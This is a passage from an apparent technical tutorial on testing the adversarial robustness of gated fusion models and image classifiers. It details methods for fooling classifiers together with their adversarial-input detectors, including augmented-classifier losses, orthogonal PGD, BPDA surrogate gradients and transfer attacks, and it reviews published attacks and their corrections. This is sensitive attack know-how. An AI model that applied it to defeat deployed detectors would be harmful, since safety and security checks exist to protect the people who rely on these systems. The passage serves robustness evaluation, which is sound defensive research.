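Another of the thirteen defences rejects an image if random noise changes its prediction too much, or if the image lies too far from the boundary with another class. Its designers attacked it using a weighted sum of four loss terms. The paper's attack instead generates an image that the model misclassifies with high confidence, then searches along the straight line back to the original for a point that passes both checks. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0%, and the defence detected none of the attacks. The same idea works on the toy model. The gate is shut at $d = 4$, but halfway back, at $d = 2$, it is open, $s$ is 0, and the car is no longer detected.

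### Fooling a classifier and its detector

Researchers studied much of this problem earlier, in work on detectors of adversarial inputs. A detector is a second network that flags suspicious inputs so that the system can reject them. *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes a typical detector, a small network that branches off a layer of the classifier and outputs the probability that the input is adversarial. The classifier stays frozen while the detector trains on equal numbers of clean and attacked images.

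Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten such methods. They treated the classifier and the detector as one augmented classifier with an extra class for "adversarial". Let $Z_F(x)_i$ be the classifier's score for class $i$ out of $N$, and let $Z_D(x)$ be the detector's score, which is positive when it flags the input. The augmented classifier is

$$G(x)_i = \begin{cases} Z_F(x)_i & i \le N,\\ (Z_D(x) + 1)\,\max_j Z_F(x)_j & i = N+1. \end{cases}$$

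As long as the largest class score is positive, the extra class scores highest exactly when the detector flags the input. An attack that makes $G$ output a chosen ordinary class therefore fools both the classifier and the detector. Carlini and Wagner chose a mostly linear $G$ over other ways of combining the two scores so that the size of the loss would not vary by orders of magnitude during the search. They warn that the most obvious loss often makes a defence look much more robust than it is.

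They tested each detector against attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The detector from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations* caught 99% of simple attacks. Against a stronger attack that ignored the detector, the best version they could train caught 81% and raised false alarms on 28% of clean images. An attack on $G$ defeated it completely. The average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images rose from 0.169 without the detector to 0.227 with it, but the two still looked the same.

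The gap between those results matters when a designer reports success against "unseen" attacks. For example, *Securing Multimodal AI through Internal Information Decomposition* (Yeon, Ha and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that compares a model's predictions from text alone, from the image alone and from both. The paper reports that the detector cuts the success rate of unseen attacks from over 90% to under 15%. An attack can be new to a detector without being designed to evade it, so such a figure doesn't establish how the detector would fare against an adaptive attack.

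For one of the ten methods, Carlini and Wagner used a penalty instead. This detector flags an image if its internal features are too unlike those of training images with the same label. The attack first found a misclassified image, then continued with a penalty that fell to zero once the image looked more typical than the median training image. The penalty therefore has a flat region, like the one in the toy model that starts at 2.6, and aiming for the median leaves a comfortable margin. The attack still worked on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but the average change rose from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice it.

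A detector that rejects an input ends the attack, but a closed gate leaves the model to decide from the remaining streams. A soft-gated fusion model needs no augmented classifier, because it already combines the gate and the task in a single differentiable output.

### Avoiding wasted budget

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, explain why a weighted sum of the classifier and detector losses is awkward to optimize. In the typical failure, which they call perturbation waste, the attack uses up its perturbation budget making the detector more confident that the input is clean while the classifier still gives the right answer, or the reverse. The right weight $\lambda$ may also change during the search, so in the worst case no fixed value works throughout.

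Their first remedy, selective gradient descent, uses no weight to combine the classifier's and detector's losses. At each step, it follows the gradient of the classifier's loss if the classifier does not yet output the wrong class the attacker wants, and the gradient of the detector's loss otherwise. On the toy model, the equivalent rule raises $d$ while the average of the two sensors still reports the car, and lowers $d$ if the average misses the car but the gate is shut. Steps of 0.9 are too coarse, so the search cycles between $d = 1.8$, where the model still reports the car, and $d = 2.7$, where the gate is shut. Halving the step back from 2.7 gives $d = 2.25$, where $s$ is about −0.13 and the attack succeeds.

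Selective descent can also undo its own progress when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions. The second remedy, orthogonal gradient descent, removes the part of one gradient that would disturb the other loss. If $t$ is the gradient of the task loss and $q$ is the gradient of the detector's or gate's loss, the attack moves along

$$t - \frac{t \cdot q}{\|q\|^2}\, q.$$

Suppose an attacker can change two pixels, with $t = (2, 1)$ and $q = (1, 0)$. The formula gives $(0, 1)$, so the attack changes only the second pixel, which raises the task loss without affecting the gate. In the toy model, the attacker can change only one number, so the subtraction leaves zero and the attack cannot change the input.

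Two details can cause errors in an implementation. The formula that Bryniarski and colleagues print, and that *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (2024) repeats, subtracts the projection onto $t$ instead of $q$ if the projection symbol has its usual meaning, so the result is just a rescaled $t$. Their description of the method is clear, though, and an evaluator can check that the update's dot product with $q$ is zero. The sign step in PGD can also undo the orthogonality. If $q = (1, 2)$ and the orthogonal update is $(2, -1)$, taking signs gives $(1, -1)$, which is not orthogonal to $q$.

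Bryniarski and colleagues tested both methods on four published detectors that nobody had yet broken. The table gives the share of attacks that produced a chosen wrong class undetected. Each detector was set to flag 5% of clean images, and attacks could change each pixel by at most 0.01. The first column of figures comes from the original evaluations.

| Detector | Original attack | Selective | Orthogonal |
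|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense Layer Analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity Inconsistency | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | not run | 98.8% |

With about three times the budget, every attack Bryniarski and colleagues ran succeeded at least 99.6% of the time at the same detector setting. The steganalysis result is weaker evidence than the others, because they rebuilt that defence and replaced its final detector with a small neural network. Neither the orthogonal update nor selective descent is best against every defence. On Dense Layer Analysis, an evaluator who tried only the orthogonal update at the smaller budget would have missed more than half of the attacks that selective descent found. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly to new defences.

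### Adaptive smoothing

The most detailed test of a soft gate under these attacks comes from image classification. Bai, Anderson and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*, combine a standard classifier, which is accurate on clean images but collapses under attack, with a robust classifier, which withstands more attacks but makes more mistakes on clean images. A gate, which they call the mixing network, outputs a weight $\alpha(x)$ between 0 and 1. If $p_{\text{std}}$ and $p_{\text{rob}}$ are the two classifiers' class probabilities, the output is

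$$\log\big((1 - \alpha(x))\, p_{\text{std}}(x) + \alpha(x)\, p_{\text{rob}}(x)\big).$$

The logarithm turns the probabilities back into scores without changing the predicted class. Standard attacks are designed to take scores, and if given probabilities they would apply a second softmax, which can mask gradients.

Unlike in a single-source attack, both classifiers receive the same attacked image. The fallback must therefore withstand the attack, so one of the classifiers is trained for robustness.

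The gate is an adapted version of the detector from *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. Bai and colleagues knew that Carlini and Wagner had broken the original, so they gave the gate features from both classifiers, taken at two depths, and trained it on stronger attacks. They then evaluated the model in four settings:

- **A, gray-box PGD:** the attack uses the gradients of both classifiers but not the gate's.
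- **B, white-box PGD:** the attack uses the gradient of the complete model.
- **C, AutoAttack:** a standard set of four attacks, three that use gradients and one that only queries the model, run on the complete model.
- **D, adaptive AutoAttack:** the same set with an added loss term that pushes $\alpha$ down, towards the standard classifier.

They trained three gates, on attacks from settings A, B and C. The next table shows each gate's accuracy on clean images and under each attack, for CIFAR-10 and the harder CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes.

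| Data | Gate trained on | Clean | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A | 92.05% | 57.22% | 56.63% | 40.04% | 39.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | B | 92.07% | 57.25% | 57.09% | 40.02% | 39.70% |
| CIFAR-10 | C | 91.51% | 56.30% | 56.29% | 42.78% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | A | 83.99% | 40.04% | 30.59% | 23.54% | 23.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | B | 83.96% | 39.80% | 34.48% | 26.37% | 26.17% |
| CIFAR-100 | C | 80.90% | 39.26% | 38.92% | 32.94% | 32.80% |

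Setting A is an attack with a frozen gate. On CIFAR-100, restoring the gate's gradient lowered the first gate's robust accuracy from 40.04% to 30.59%, so nearly a quarter of the images that had counted as robust were not. The ranking of the three CIFAR-100 gates is also wrong under Setting A, where the gray-box-trained gate is slightly ahead. Under AutoAttack, that gate is more than nine points behind the one trained on AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, the gate's gradient made a difference of at most 0.6 points, so an evaluator who had tested only that dataset could easily have concluded that freezing the gate was harmless.

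The same rows show how a gate performs against attacks it was not trained on. On CIFAR-100, the gate trained on gray-box PGD scored 40.04% against that attack and 23.54% against AutoAttack. The robust classifier alone scored 36.98% against AutoAttack, so adding this gate lowered robustness by more than 13 points. With a gate trained on AutoAttack, the model made 404 more mistakes out of 10,000 under AutoAttack than the robust classifier alone, a loss of about four points, but classified 1,173 more clean images correctly. On CIFAR-10, even the best gate reached only 42.78% under AutoAttack, compared with 53.09% for its robust classifier alone.

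Setting D adds almost nothing to setting C, but this is only modest evidence that the gate can resist a targeted attack. Bai and colleagues had already trained the gate against this tactic by including a randomly weighted term that pushed $\alpha$ down when they generated the training attacks. In one row, D leaves accuracy slightly higher than C does. An extra gate term can weaken an attack, so the safest figure counts an image as robust only if it survives both C and D.

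### The final model and its successor

Bai and colleagues used stronger classifiers for their main result. Their CIFAR-100 model scored 85.21% on clean images and 38.72% under AutoAttack, which could change each pixel by up to 8/255. It was about ten points more accurate than its robust classifier on clean images and about four points less accurate under attack. When they submitted the paper, it was the second most robust CIFAR-100 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard.

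Much of that robustness doesn't depend on the gate telling clean images from attacked ones. In the final CIFAR-100 models, Bai and colleagues restricted $\alpha$ to between 0.84 and 0.99 in one and between 0.815 and 0.915 in the other, so the robust classifier always has most of the weight. They also prove a guarantee that holds however badly the standard classifier fails. The worst it can do is put all its probability on one wrong class, which adds $1 - \alpha$ to that class. If the robust classifier is correct and leads every other class by at least

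$$\frac{1 - \alpha}{\alpha},$$

the mixture is correct too. At $\alpha = 0.84$ the required lead is 0.19. Even an attacker with complete control of the gate could not push $\alpha$ below its lower limit, so wherever the robust classifier keeps that lead throughout the budget, the attack fails.

A separate comparison isolates the gate's contribution. On CIFAR-10, Bai and colleagues adjusted each model to a clean accuracy of about 90% and ran white-box PGD. A constant $\alpha$, which gives an attacker no gate to exploit, had a robust accuracy of 52.6%. The best gate in that comparison reached 55.1%, only 2.5 points higher.

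There is little sign of gradient masking. AutoAttack raises a warning if its query-only attack lowers accuracy by at least 0.2 points after the gradient attacks have finished, and it raised none for the final models. It did raise one for another model in the same CIFAR-10 comparison, and an adaptive attack lowered that model's robust accuracy from 71.28% to 64.20%. In tests with a constant $\alpha$ above 0.55, attacks on either classifier alone did less damage than an attack on the complete mixture, which is also what one would expect if the mixture's gradients are useful.

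Bai and colleagues report that OODRobustBench, a benchmark that includes attacks unlike those used in training, found the mixed classifier to have state-of-the-art robustness to such attacks. This outside evidence supports the claim that the model's robustness extends beyond its training attacks, but it doesn't show whether someone who set out to defeat this particular gate could do better than setting D.

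In the successor, *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) replace the gate network with a constant $\alpha$. They adjust the robust classifier's scores with a three-parameter function, so that it becomes more confident when it is likely to be right. On CIFAR-100, they report 7.86 points more clean accuracy than the best robust model without mixing, and 0.87 points less accuracy under attack. They evaluated it with AutoAttack and with stronger attacks adapted to the design.

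Removing the gate network does not remove the selection step. MixedNUTS gives the standard classifier's top class a probability of exactly 1. When the two classifiers disagree, the mixture follows the robust classifier only if that classifier's probability for its own top class exceeds its probability for the standard classifier's choice by more than $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$. This rule is a hard gate with a threshold, and the standard classifier's side of it has no usable gradient, which the attacks in MixedNUTS had to work around. The rule also suggests a consistent objective for retesting the model. An attack could make the standard classifier choose a particular wrong class and reduce the robust classifier's lead over that same class until it falls below the threshold.

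## Replacing the hard gate with a smooth one during the attack

When a hard gate gives an attack no gradient, the evaluator can approximate one by replacing the gate with a smooth function. The attack uses this function only to work out how to change the input, and still runs the real gate to compute the model's output. Athalye and colleagues used this method to break thermometer encoding and named it backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

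### The algorithm

In a single-source attack on stream $i$ of a gated fusion model, each iteration of BPDA has three steps:

1. Run the real model, hard gate included, on the current input. If this is the most damaging input so far, save it.
2. Backpropagate from the task loss. At the gate, use the derivative of the smooth stand-in instead of the gate's own derivative, which is zero.
3. Move stream $i$ by one PGD step, measuring the budget from the original input.

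The attack succeeds if the real model gets the saved input wrong. The stand-in is used only to guide the search, so a poor one can make the attack fail but can't produce a false success. An evaluator can therefore try crude stand-ins.

The crudest substitute is the identity function. Many defences clean an image with some function $g$ before passing it to the classifier $f$. Cleaning changes the image only slightly, so $g(x) \approx x$. Athalye and colleagues therefore treat the derivative of $g$ as 1, so they compute the classifier's gradient at the cleaned image and apply it to the original. This was enough to defeat JPEG compression and a defence that reduces the number of brightness levels. BPDA also cut the accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, from a claimed 46% to 9%.

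BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so it often needs more iterations than an attack with exact gradients. Athalye and colleagues also found that the stand-in should be used only in the backward pass. Using it in both passes made the attack useless against PixelDefend and many times weaker against thermometer encoding. The thermometer attack is probably weaker because a smooth ramp in the forward pass gives the classifier fractional values it was not trained on.

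### Sigmoid and softmax stand-ins

The identity function doesn't suit a gate, because a gate turns a score into a weight. For a gate that opens when a reliability score $r$ reaches a threshold $\tau$, the usual stand-in is the sigmoid

$$\sigma\big(k(r - \tau)\big),$$

where $k$ sets the steepness. Its slope is $k/4$ at the threshold and fades on both sides.

For a top-1 gate, the usual smooth replacement is a softmax that divides the scores by a temperature $T$ before exponentiating them. With scores of 0.4 for the camera and 0.6 for the radar, the camera's weight is 0.45 at $T = 1$, 0.12 at $T = 0.1$ and about two billionths at $T = 0.01$. The hard gate gives it exactly zero. With two streams, a softmax at temperature $T$ is the same function as a sigmoid with steepness $k = 1/T$.

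### An attack that cannot start

A correct smooth replacement for the gate can still leave the attack with no gradient. For example, the top-1 gate with scores of 0.4 for the camera and 0.6 for the radar keeps the radar and drops the camera. In this example, both features equal 1, since the sensors agree on clean input, and the attacker controls the camera and wants to lower the fused feature $z$.

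Many programmers would apply the straight-through estimator to the gate's weights alone. On the backward pass, raising the camera's score then raises its weight at a rate of $0.45 \times 0.55$ and lowers the radar's weight at the same rate. The gate term is

$$0.45 \cdot 0.55 \cdot (1 - 1) = 0,$$

because the two features are equal. The feature term is zero too, because the gate has dropped the camera, so PGD stays at the clean input just as it would with no stand-in at all.

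A random start breaks the tie, but not always in a useful direction. If the noise lowers the camera feature to 0.9, raising the camera's score lowers $z$, so the attack raises the score. If the noise raises the feature to 1.1, raising the score increases $z$, so the attack lowers the score instead. The feature term is zero in both cases, so the gradient does not push the camera feature down until the gate has switched.

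The remedy is to use soft weights for the whole fusion step on the backward pass. Write $h_j$ for the hard weights, $p_j$ for the soft ones, and $\mathrm{sg}(\cdot)$ for PyTorch's `detach()`, which blocks the gradient. The two versions are

$$z_{\text{gate only}} = \sum_j \big[p_j + \mathrm{sg}(h_j - p_j)\big]\, e_j,$$

$$z_{\text{whole fusion}} = \sum_j p_j e_j + \mathrm{sg}\Big(\sum_j h_j e_j - \sum_j p_j e_j\Big).$$

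They produce the same number on the forward pass. On the backward pass, the whole-fusion version gives the camera feature a derivative of 0.45, so the attack starts by lowering that feature. Once the camera feature falls below the radar's, the gate term of the gradient also becomes non-zero, and the attack raises the camera's score. When that score passes 0.6, the real gate switches to the camera and $z$ drops to the camera feature's current value.

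Code that skips the encoder of a dropped stream has no $e_j$ to put in the sum, so the evaluator has to change the code to run every encoder during the attack. The evaluator can detect this problem in a minute by printing the size of the gradient at a few clean inputs.

### Gumbel noise, relaxed top-k and plain averages

Another option is Gumbel-softmax, the subject of *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016), which adds a draw from the Gumbel distribution to each score before applying the softmax. The chance that a stream gets the highest noisy score equals its softmax weight without the noise. The straight-through version, described in *Beyond ReinMax* (2026), makes a hard choice from the noisy scores on the forward pass and differentiates a softmax of the same noisy scores on the backward pass.

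In the example, the gate selects the camera in 45% of the draws. The camera's feature passes the full gradient in those draws and none in the rest, so over many draws it passes an average of 0.45 of the gradient, the same as with soft weights. The noise is only for the search, so unless the deployed gate is random, the evaluator must judge success with the noise switched off.

Researchers developed these estimators for training, and much of what they learned about temperature also applies to attacks. A low temperature brings the softmax closer to the hard choice but makes the gradient vary more between draws. *A Review of the Gumbel-max Trick and its Extensions* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and an attacker can reduce the variance by averaging more draws.

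The same review points out that a fully relaxed version, soft on both the forward and backward passes, needs the rest of the network to accept fractional weights. According to *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator* (2020), straight-through methods need the rest of the network to work only with all-or-nothing choices. In gated fusion, a detection head that has only received one stream at a time may respond strangely to a 45/55 blend, so attacks on the blended model may not transfer to the hard-gated one.

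A gate that keeps $k$ streams needs a relaxed top-k. One simple form gives stream $i$ the weight $\sigma((a_i - t)/T)$, with $t$ chosen so that the weights add up to $k$. For scores of 2, 1 and 0.5 with $k = 2$, the hard gate gives weights of 1, 1 and 0. The relaxed weights are 0.93, 0.66 and 0.41 at $T = 0.5$, and 1.00, 0.92 and 0.08 at $T = 0.1$. At $T = 0.5$, a small rise in the third score increases the third stream's weight at a rate of 0.26 and reduces the second's at a rate of 0.21, a shift that the hard gate's gradient omits.

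The last option is to ignore the scores and give every stream equal weight. A plain average passes gradient to every feature and has no temperature to tune, but it doesn't account for when the gate will shut. On the toy model from the first section, an attack using it pushes the camera's disturbance $d$ to 4, where the real gate has dropped the camera. The attack then succeeds only if it saved an input with $d$ between 2 and 2.6 along the way.

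### Choosing the temperature

The toy model shows what the steepness does. Replace its hard gate with a camera weight of $0.5\,\sigma(k(2.6 - d))$ on both passes, which makes a surrogate with fused score

$$s = 1 - 0.5\,d\,\sigma\big(k(2.6 - d)\big).$$

PGD on the real gate got stuck at $d = 2.7$. With $k = 4$, the surrogate's slope there is +1.10, so an attack minimizing $s$ moves back towards smaller $d$, which is the correct direction. It settles near $d = 2.1$, where the surrogate scores about 0.08 and still reports the car. The real model scores −0.05 there and misses the car. An evaluator who judged success on the surrogate would therefore record a successful attack as a failure.

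| $k$ | Slope at $d = 2.7$ | Slope at $d = 4$ | Settles near | Surrogate's $s$ | Real $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.08 | +0.06 | 3.4 | 0.32 | 1 (gate shut) |
| 4 | +1.10 | +0.03 | 2.1 | 0.08 | −0.05 |
| 10 | +2.52 | +0.00002 | 2.3 | −0.10 | −0.15 |
| 20 | +2.78 | about $10^{-11}$ | 2.4 | −0.18 | −0.20 |

At $k = 0.5$ the surrogate hardly resembles the gate, and its optimum lies where the real gate is closed. Steeper surrogates have optima closer to the true one at $d = 2.6$, where the real score is −0.3, but they become nearly flat further out.

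In this one-dimensional model, even a slope of $10^{-11}$ would be enough, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign. In a real network, a contribution that small is added to many others in each pixel's gradient, and the larger ones determine the sign. At $k = 100$, the sigmoid underflows at $d = 4$ in 32-bit arithmetic, so the slope is exactly zero.

Annealing avoids the need to pick a single value of $k$. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* starts training at a high temperature and lowers it to a small but non-zero one, and an attack can do the same by raising $k$. On the toy model, an attack that starts at $d = 4$ with $k = 4$ returns to $d = 2.1$, and raising $k$ to 20 then moves it to $d = 2.4$.

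Research on spiking neural networks offers a more systematic rule. A unit in such a network fires only when its stored charge passes a threshold, so it has the same missing derivative as a hard gate. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, measure how far a stand-in's gradient has vanished at distance $x$ from the threshold. If $g$ is the stand-in's slope, scaled so that the area under it is 1, their measure is

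$$G(x) = \int_{-|x|}^{|x|} g(t)\,dt,$$

the share of that area lying closer to the threshold than $x$. At 0 the input sits on the threshold, and near 1 almost no slope remains. Their attack tracks each unit's average distance from its threshold as the search proceeds, and sets the steepness in inverse proportion to it, so that $G$ stays near a chosen target.

For a sigmoid, $G(x) = \tanh(k|x|/2)$. With a target of 0.87, which Wang and colleagues use in one illustration, the toy model's gate would have $k \approx 1.9$ at $d = 4$ and $k \approx 27$ at $d = 2.7$. The slope at $d = 4$ is then about 0.2 instead of $10^{-11}$. The stand-in also sharpens automatically as the attack nears the threshold.

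Their attack had higher success rates across several training methods, architectures and types of unit, and they concluded that earlier work had significantly overestimated the robustness of these networks. Even with the better stand-in, ordinary PGD had not converged on their robust models after hundreds of iterations, so they also changed how the attack sets its step size.

A simpler precaution is to run the attack with several stand-ins. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that evaluators commonly reuse the stand-in from training, which may make the attack ineffective. It instead attacks each input with different stand-ins from a set until one works. For a gate trained with a straight-through estimator, the evaluator would try the developer's gradient along with several others.

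### How much the stand-in changes the result

The choice of replacement can decide the outcome of an evaluation. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked defences that compress and rebuild an image before classifying it. Most of these compressors are neural networks, so the attack could use their true gradients. It could also use BPDA with the identity function, or BPDA with a separate network trained to imitate the compressor. The table gives robust accuracy on ImageNet with a budget of 8/255 and ten PGD steps. For JPEG, which has no true gradient, the first column of figures comes from a smooth version of the algorithm.

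| Compressor | True gradient | Identity | Trained imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.7% | 3.2% | 0.02% |
| JPEG | 5.2% | 10.0% | 0.2% |
| ELIC | 9.0% | 27.2% | 5.0% |
| HiFiC | 6.7% | 32.2% | 8.0% |
| CRDR, high realism | 23.9% | 50.8% | 26.6% |

Hyperprior's true gradient is useless to an attacker. Attacking with it left accuracy at 78.7%, the same as with no attack, and replacing the gradient with random noise worked about as well. Accuracy was still 79% after 400 steps, but an attack that ignored the compressor and targeted the bare classifier lowered it to 27.2%.

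On CRDR the ranking reverses, and an evaluator who relied on the identity function would have reported more than twice the robust accuracy that remained under an attack using the true gradient. The trained imitation was best or within three points of the best in every row. An evaluator could do the same with a gate by training a small smooth network to predict the gate's weights from its inputs.

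Ten steps were too few, however, and most of the robustness in the table disappeared when the attack ran for longer. With 400 steps and the true gradient, on 5,000 images, the high-realism CRDR model fell to 6.5% and the low-realism version to 1.5%. That difference is consistent with Räber and colleagues' argument that realistic reconstruction gives a defence some genuine robustness.

*PurSAMERE* (2026), another defence that cleans images before classification, reports 69.08% under a 20-step BPDA attack, against 39.16% for the previous best. The attack uses the identity function as its stand-in, which was the weakest choice for four of the five compressors above. The figure is therefore weak evidence of PurSAMERE's robustness until the defence is also tested with an attack that uses a trained imitation.

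*DRIFT* (2025) reports 60.19% for its own defence on one classifier under BPDA with averaging over randomness. On two other classifiers, DRIFT stays above 50% while older defences such as JPEG fall below 10%. The low figures for the older defences confirm that the attack code works, but a stand-in that works for attacking JPEG may not work for attacking DRIFT.

BPDA can also do slightly worse than plain PGD. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025), an attack combining BPDA with averaging was mostly 5 to 10 points stronger than PGD on two datasets of industrial images and slightly weaker on a third dataset. Athalye and colleagues recommend running many attacks and keeping the strongest for each image.

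Approximate gradients can work better than exact ones even when a model has no hard step. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (Shor, Fetaya and colleagues, 2025) tests classifiers that first fit a small neural network to each image and then classify the fitted parameters. Exact gradients shrink as they pass back through the entire fitting loop.

On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, attacks with a budget of 16/256 lowered accuracy to 54% when they used exact gradients and to 44% when they cut the gradients into short segments. AutoAttack lowered it to 35%. At twice the budget, AutoAttack lowered accuracy to 5%, compared with 34% for the best approximate attack. Cutting the gradients may also help against a gate that carries its state over many video frames.

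### Transferring from a surrogate, then fine-tuning

A surrogate attack and an attack on the real gate fail in different places. In the toy model, an attack starting from $d = 4$ gets no gradient from the real gate, while the surrogate with $k = 4$ brings it back to $d = 2.1$. The surrogate attack stops there, at a real score of −0.05, because the surrogate's camera weight has already begun to fall.

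At $d = 2.1$, the real gate is open and the score has an exact slope of −0.5. If the evaluator switches to the real model and takes steps of 0.1, the attack reaches $d = 2.6$ and a score of −0.3, the lowest the attacker can achieve. The next step closes the gate, but this does no harm if the attack has saved its best input. The attack needs two stages because the surrogate finds the branch where it can work, and the real gradient then finds the lowest score within that branch.

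BPDA can reach the same point in one run. Starting from $d = 2.7$ with $k = 4$ and steps of 0.1, its first step reaches 2.6. The stand-in's gradient then moves it down to about 2.1, so this attack too has to save the best input it finds.

Fine-tuning fails when the transferred attack starts where the real gate is shut, because it has no gradient to follow there. This happens with the $k = 0.5$ surrogate, on which the attack settles near 3.4. Transferring from surrogates with several values of $k$ guards against this.

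### The attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere"

One instructive published case of surrogate transfer involves an image classifier with a selection rule across its layers. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) observed that after an attack on a network's final output, most of its earlier layers still recognise the original object, so they attached a simple classifier to each layer and combined the predictions. The model also receives each image at four resolutions, with random noise, shifts and colour changes.

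Averaging the layers would let one badly fooled layer dominate, so they designed a rule called CrossMax:

1. From each layer's class scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer gives the class.
3. For each class, take the third-highest remaining score across the layers, and predict the class for which this is largest.

For ensembles of equally good models, the median replaces the third-highest score.

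Suppose, ignoring the two subtractions, that five layers score a wrong class at 0, −1, −3, −4 and −5. Only the layer with the third-highest score, −3, receives a gradient. If the attack raises that score to −0.9, it becomes the second-highest, and the gradient jumps to the layer that scored −1, which is now third.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan intended this, and call it a "cat-and-mouse-like setup for the attacker". When two layers swap places, only the gradient jumps. The combined score stays continuous, unlike a hard gate's output, because the two layers' scores are equal at that moment.

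They reported robust accuracy of about 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255, using ensembles of three such models and no adversarial training. The CIFAR-100 figure was about five points above the best entry on the RobustBench leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 figure comes from 128 images, which gives it a standard error of about four points. They ran AutoAttack's version for randomised models only at the end and deliberately did not tune it to their defence, so the test was not an adaptive attack.

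Two other observations seemed to support the claim. Attacks on the model produced changes that people could interpret, such as features of the target class, and Fort and Lakshminarayanan thought it very likely that CrossMax was not accidentally masking gradients. In an ensemble of ten separate models, CrossMax had 17 times the robust accuracy of a plain average on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 6/255. But that comparison used gradient attacks, and a rule that hides gradients would produce the same advantage.

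Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested the defence in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). Their main change was to replace CrossMax with the mean of the layers' predictions while searching for adversarial images. They then tested those images on the real model. With five layers, the mean gives each layer a fifth of the gradient at every step. They also averaged gradients over several draws of the model's random noise.

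The figures below come from the corrected February 2025 version, which has a new title, *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, and three more authors.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Transfer from the mean | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| With averaging over randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With more steps and a hinge loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
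| Better of two attacks on each image | 10.9% | 13.6% |

The hinge loss works on the gap between class scores instead of on probabilities.

Replacing the selection rule with a mean lowered robust accuracy by 21.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 12.4 on CIFAR-100, or about 42% and 36% of the total fall. Averaging over randomness lowered it by 5.1 and 2.7 points, 10% or less of the total on each dataset. The longer search with a different loss lowered it by another 16.2 and 5.7 points. These shares depend on the order of the steps, since averaging might have had a larger or smaller effect if it had been added before the mean. Still, CrossMax inflated the robustness figures far more than the noise did, and on CIFAR-10 ordinary under-optimisation inflated them nearly as much as CrossMax.

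The result doesn't carry over directly to gated fusion. Every layer in this model reads the same attacked image, so an attack on the mean can move all of them towards the wrong class at once. In a single-source attack, the other sensors' inputs don't change, so a stronger perturbation to the attacked stream increases its disagreement with them, and this disagreement makes many gates shut. A plain average is therefore a weaker surrogate for a fusion gate than it was for CrossMax, and a sigmoid or softmax that includes the gate's scores is a better first choice.

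### The reply and the correction

The first version of the attack reported much lower figures, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that these figures were wrong because the attack ran in up to 20 rounds and treated each round's output as the original image for the next. Each round stayed within 8/255 of its own starting point, but the total change grew to about 16/255 after two rounds and 31/255 after four, and could reach 160/255. Jie Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the error in December 2024.

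Any multi-stage attack can go wrong in this way, including a transfer attack followed by fine-tuning, because the second stage starts from an image that the first has already changed. One line of code comparing the final input with the original would catch the error.

The corrected attack has no fine-tuning stage, so its results are evidence for transfer from a surrogate but not for fine-tuning. The defence keeps some robustness under this attack, though much less than originally claimed.

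Fort measured more than 20% on CIFAR-100 when he ran his own attack, within the budget, on a larger model that combines 54 layers. He calls this figure preliminary. Jie Zhang's team had tested a demonstration version from a public notebook, so the two results do not contradict each other.

Fort also questions the budget. At a lecture, he showed two successfully attacked images with a short list of possible classes, and most of the audience chose the same wrong answer as the model, such as "road" for a house. Two images are too few to show how often this happens. If it is common, people would also misread some of the images counted as failures in the table, and an evaluator would have to look at them before counting them against the model.

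## Attacking each choice the gate can make separately

When there are only a few sensors, a hard gate has few possible choices, so the evaluator can often attack each one separately. The evaluator fixes one choice, attacks the smooth model that remains, and repeats this for every other choice. This avoids the need for a smooth stand-in to estimate how the gate will respond to a change in the input.

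### One attack per branch

Write $g$ for the gate's choice and $f_j$ for branch $j$, the model with that choice fixed at $j$. To keep the notation short, let $x+\delta$ mean the input with only the attacked stream changed. The evaluator solves one problem for each branch:

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; L\big(f_j(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(x+\delta) = j.$$

Every allowed input belongs to exactly one branch, so the largest of these maxima is the largest task loss the attacker can cause in the complete model.

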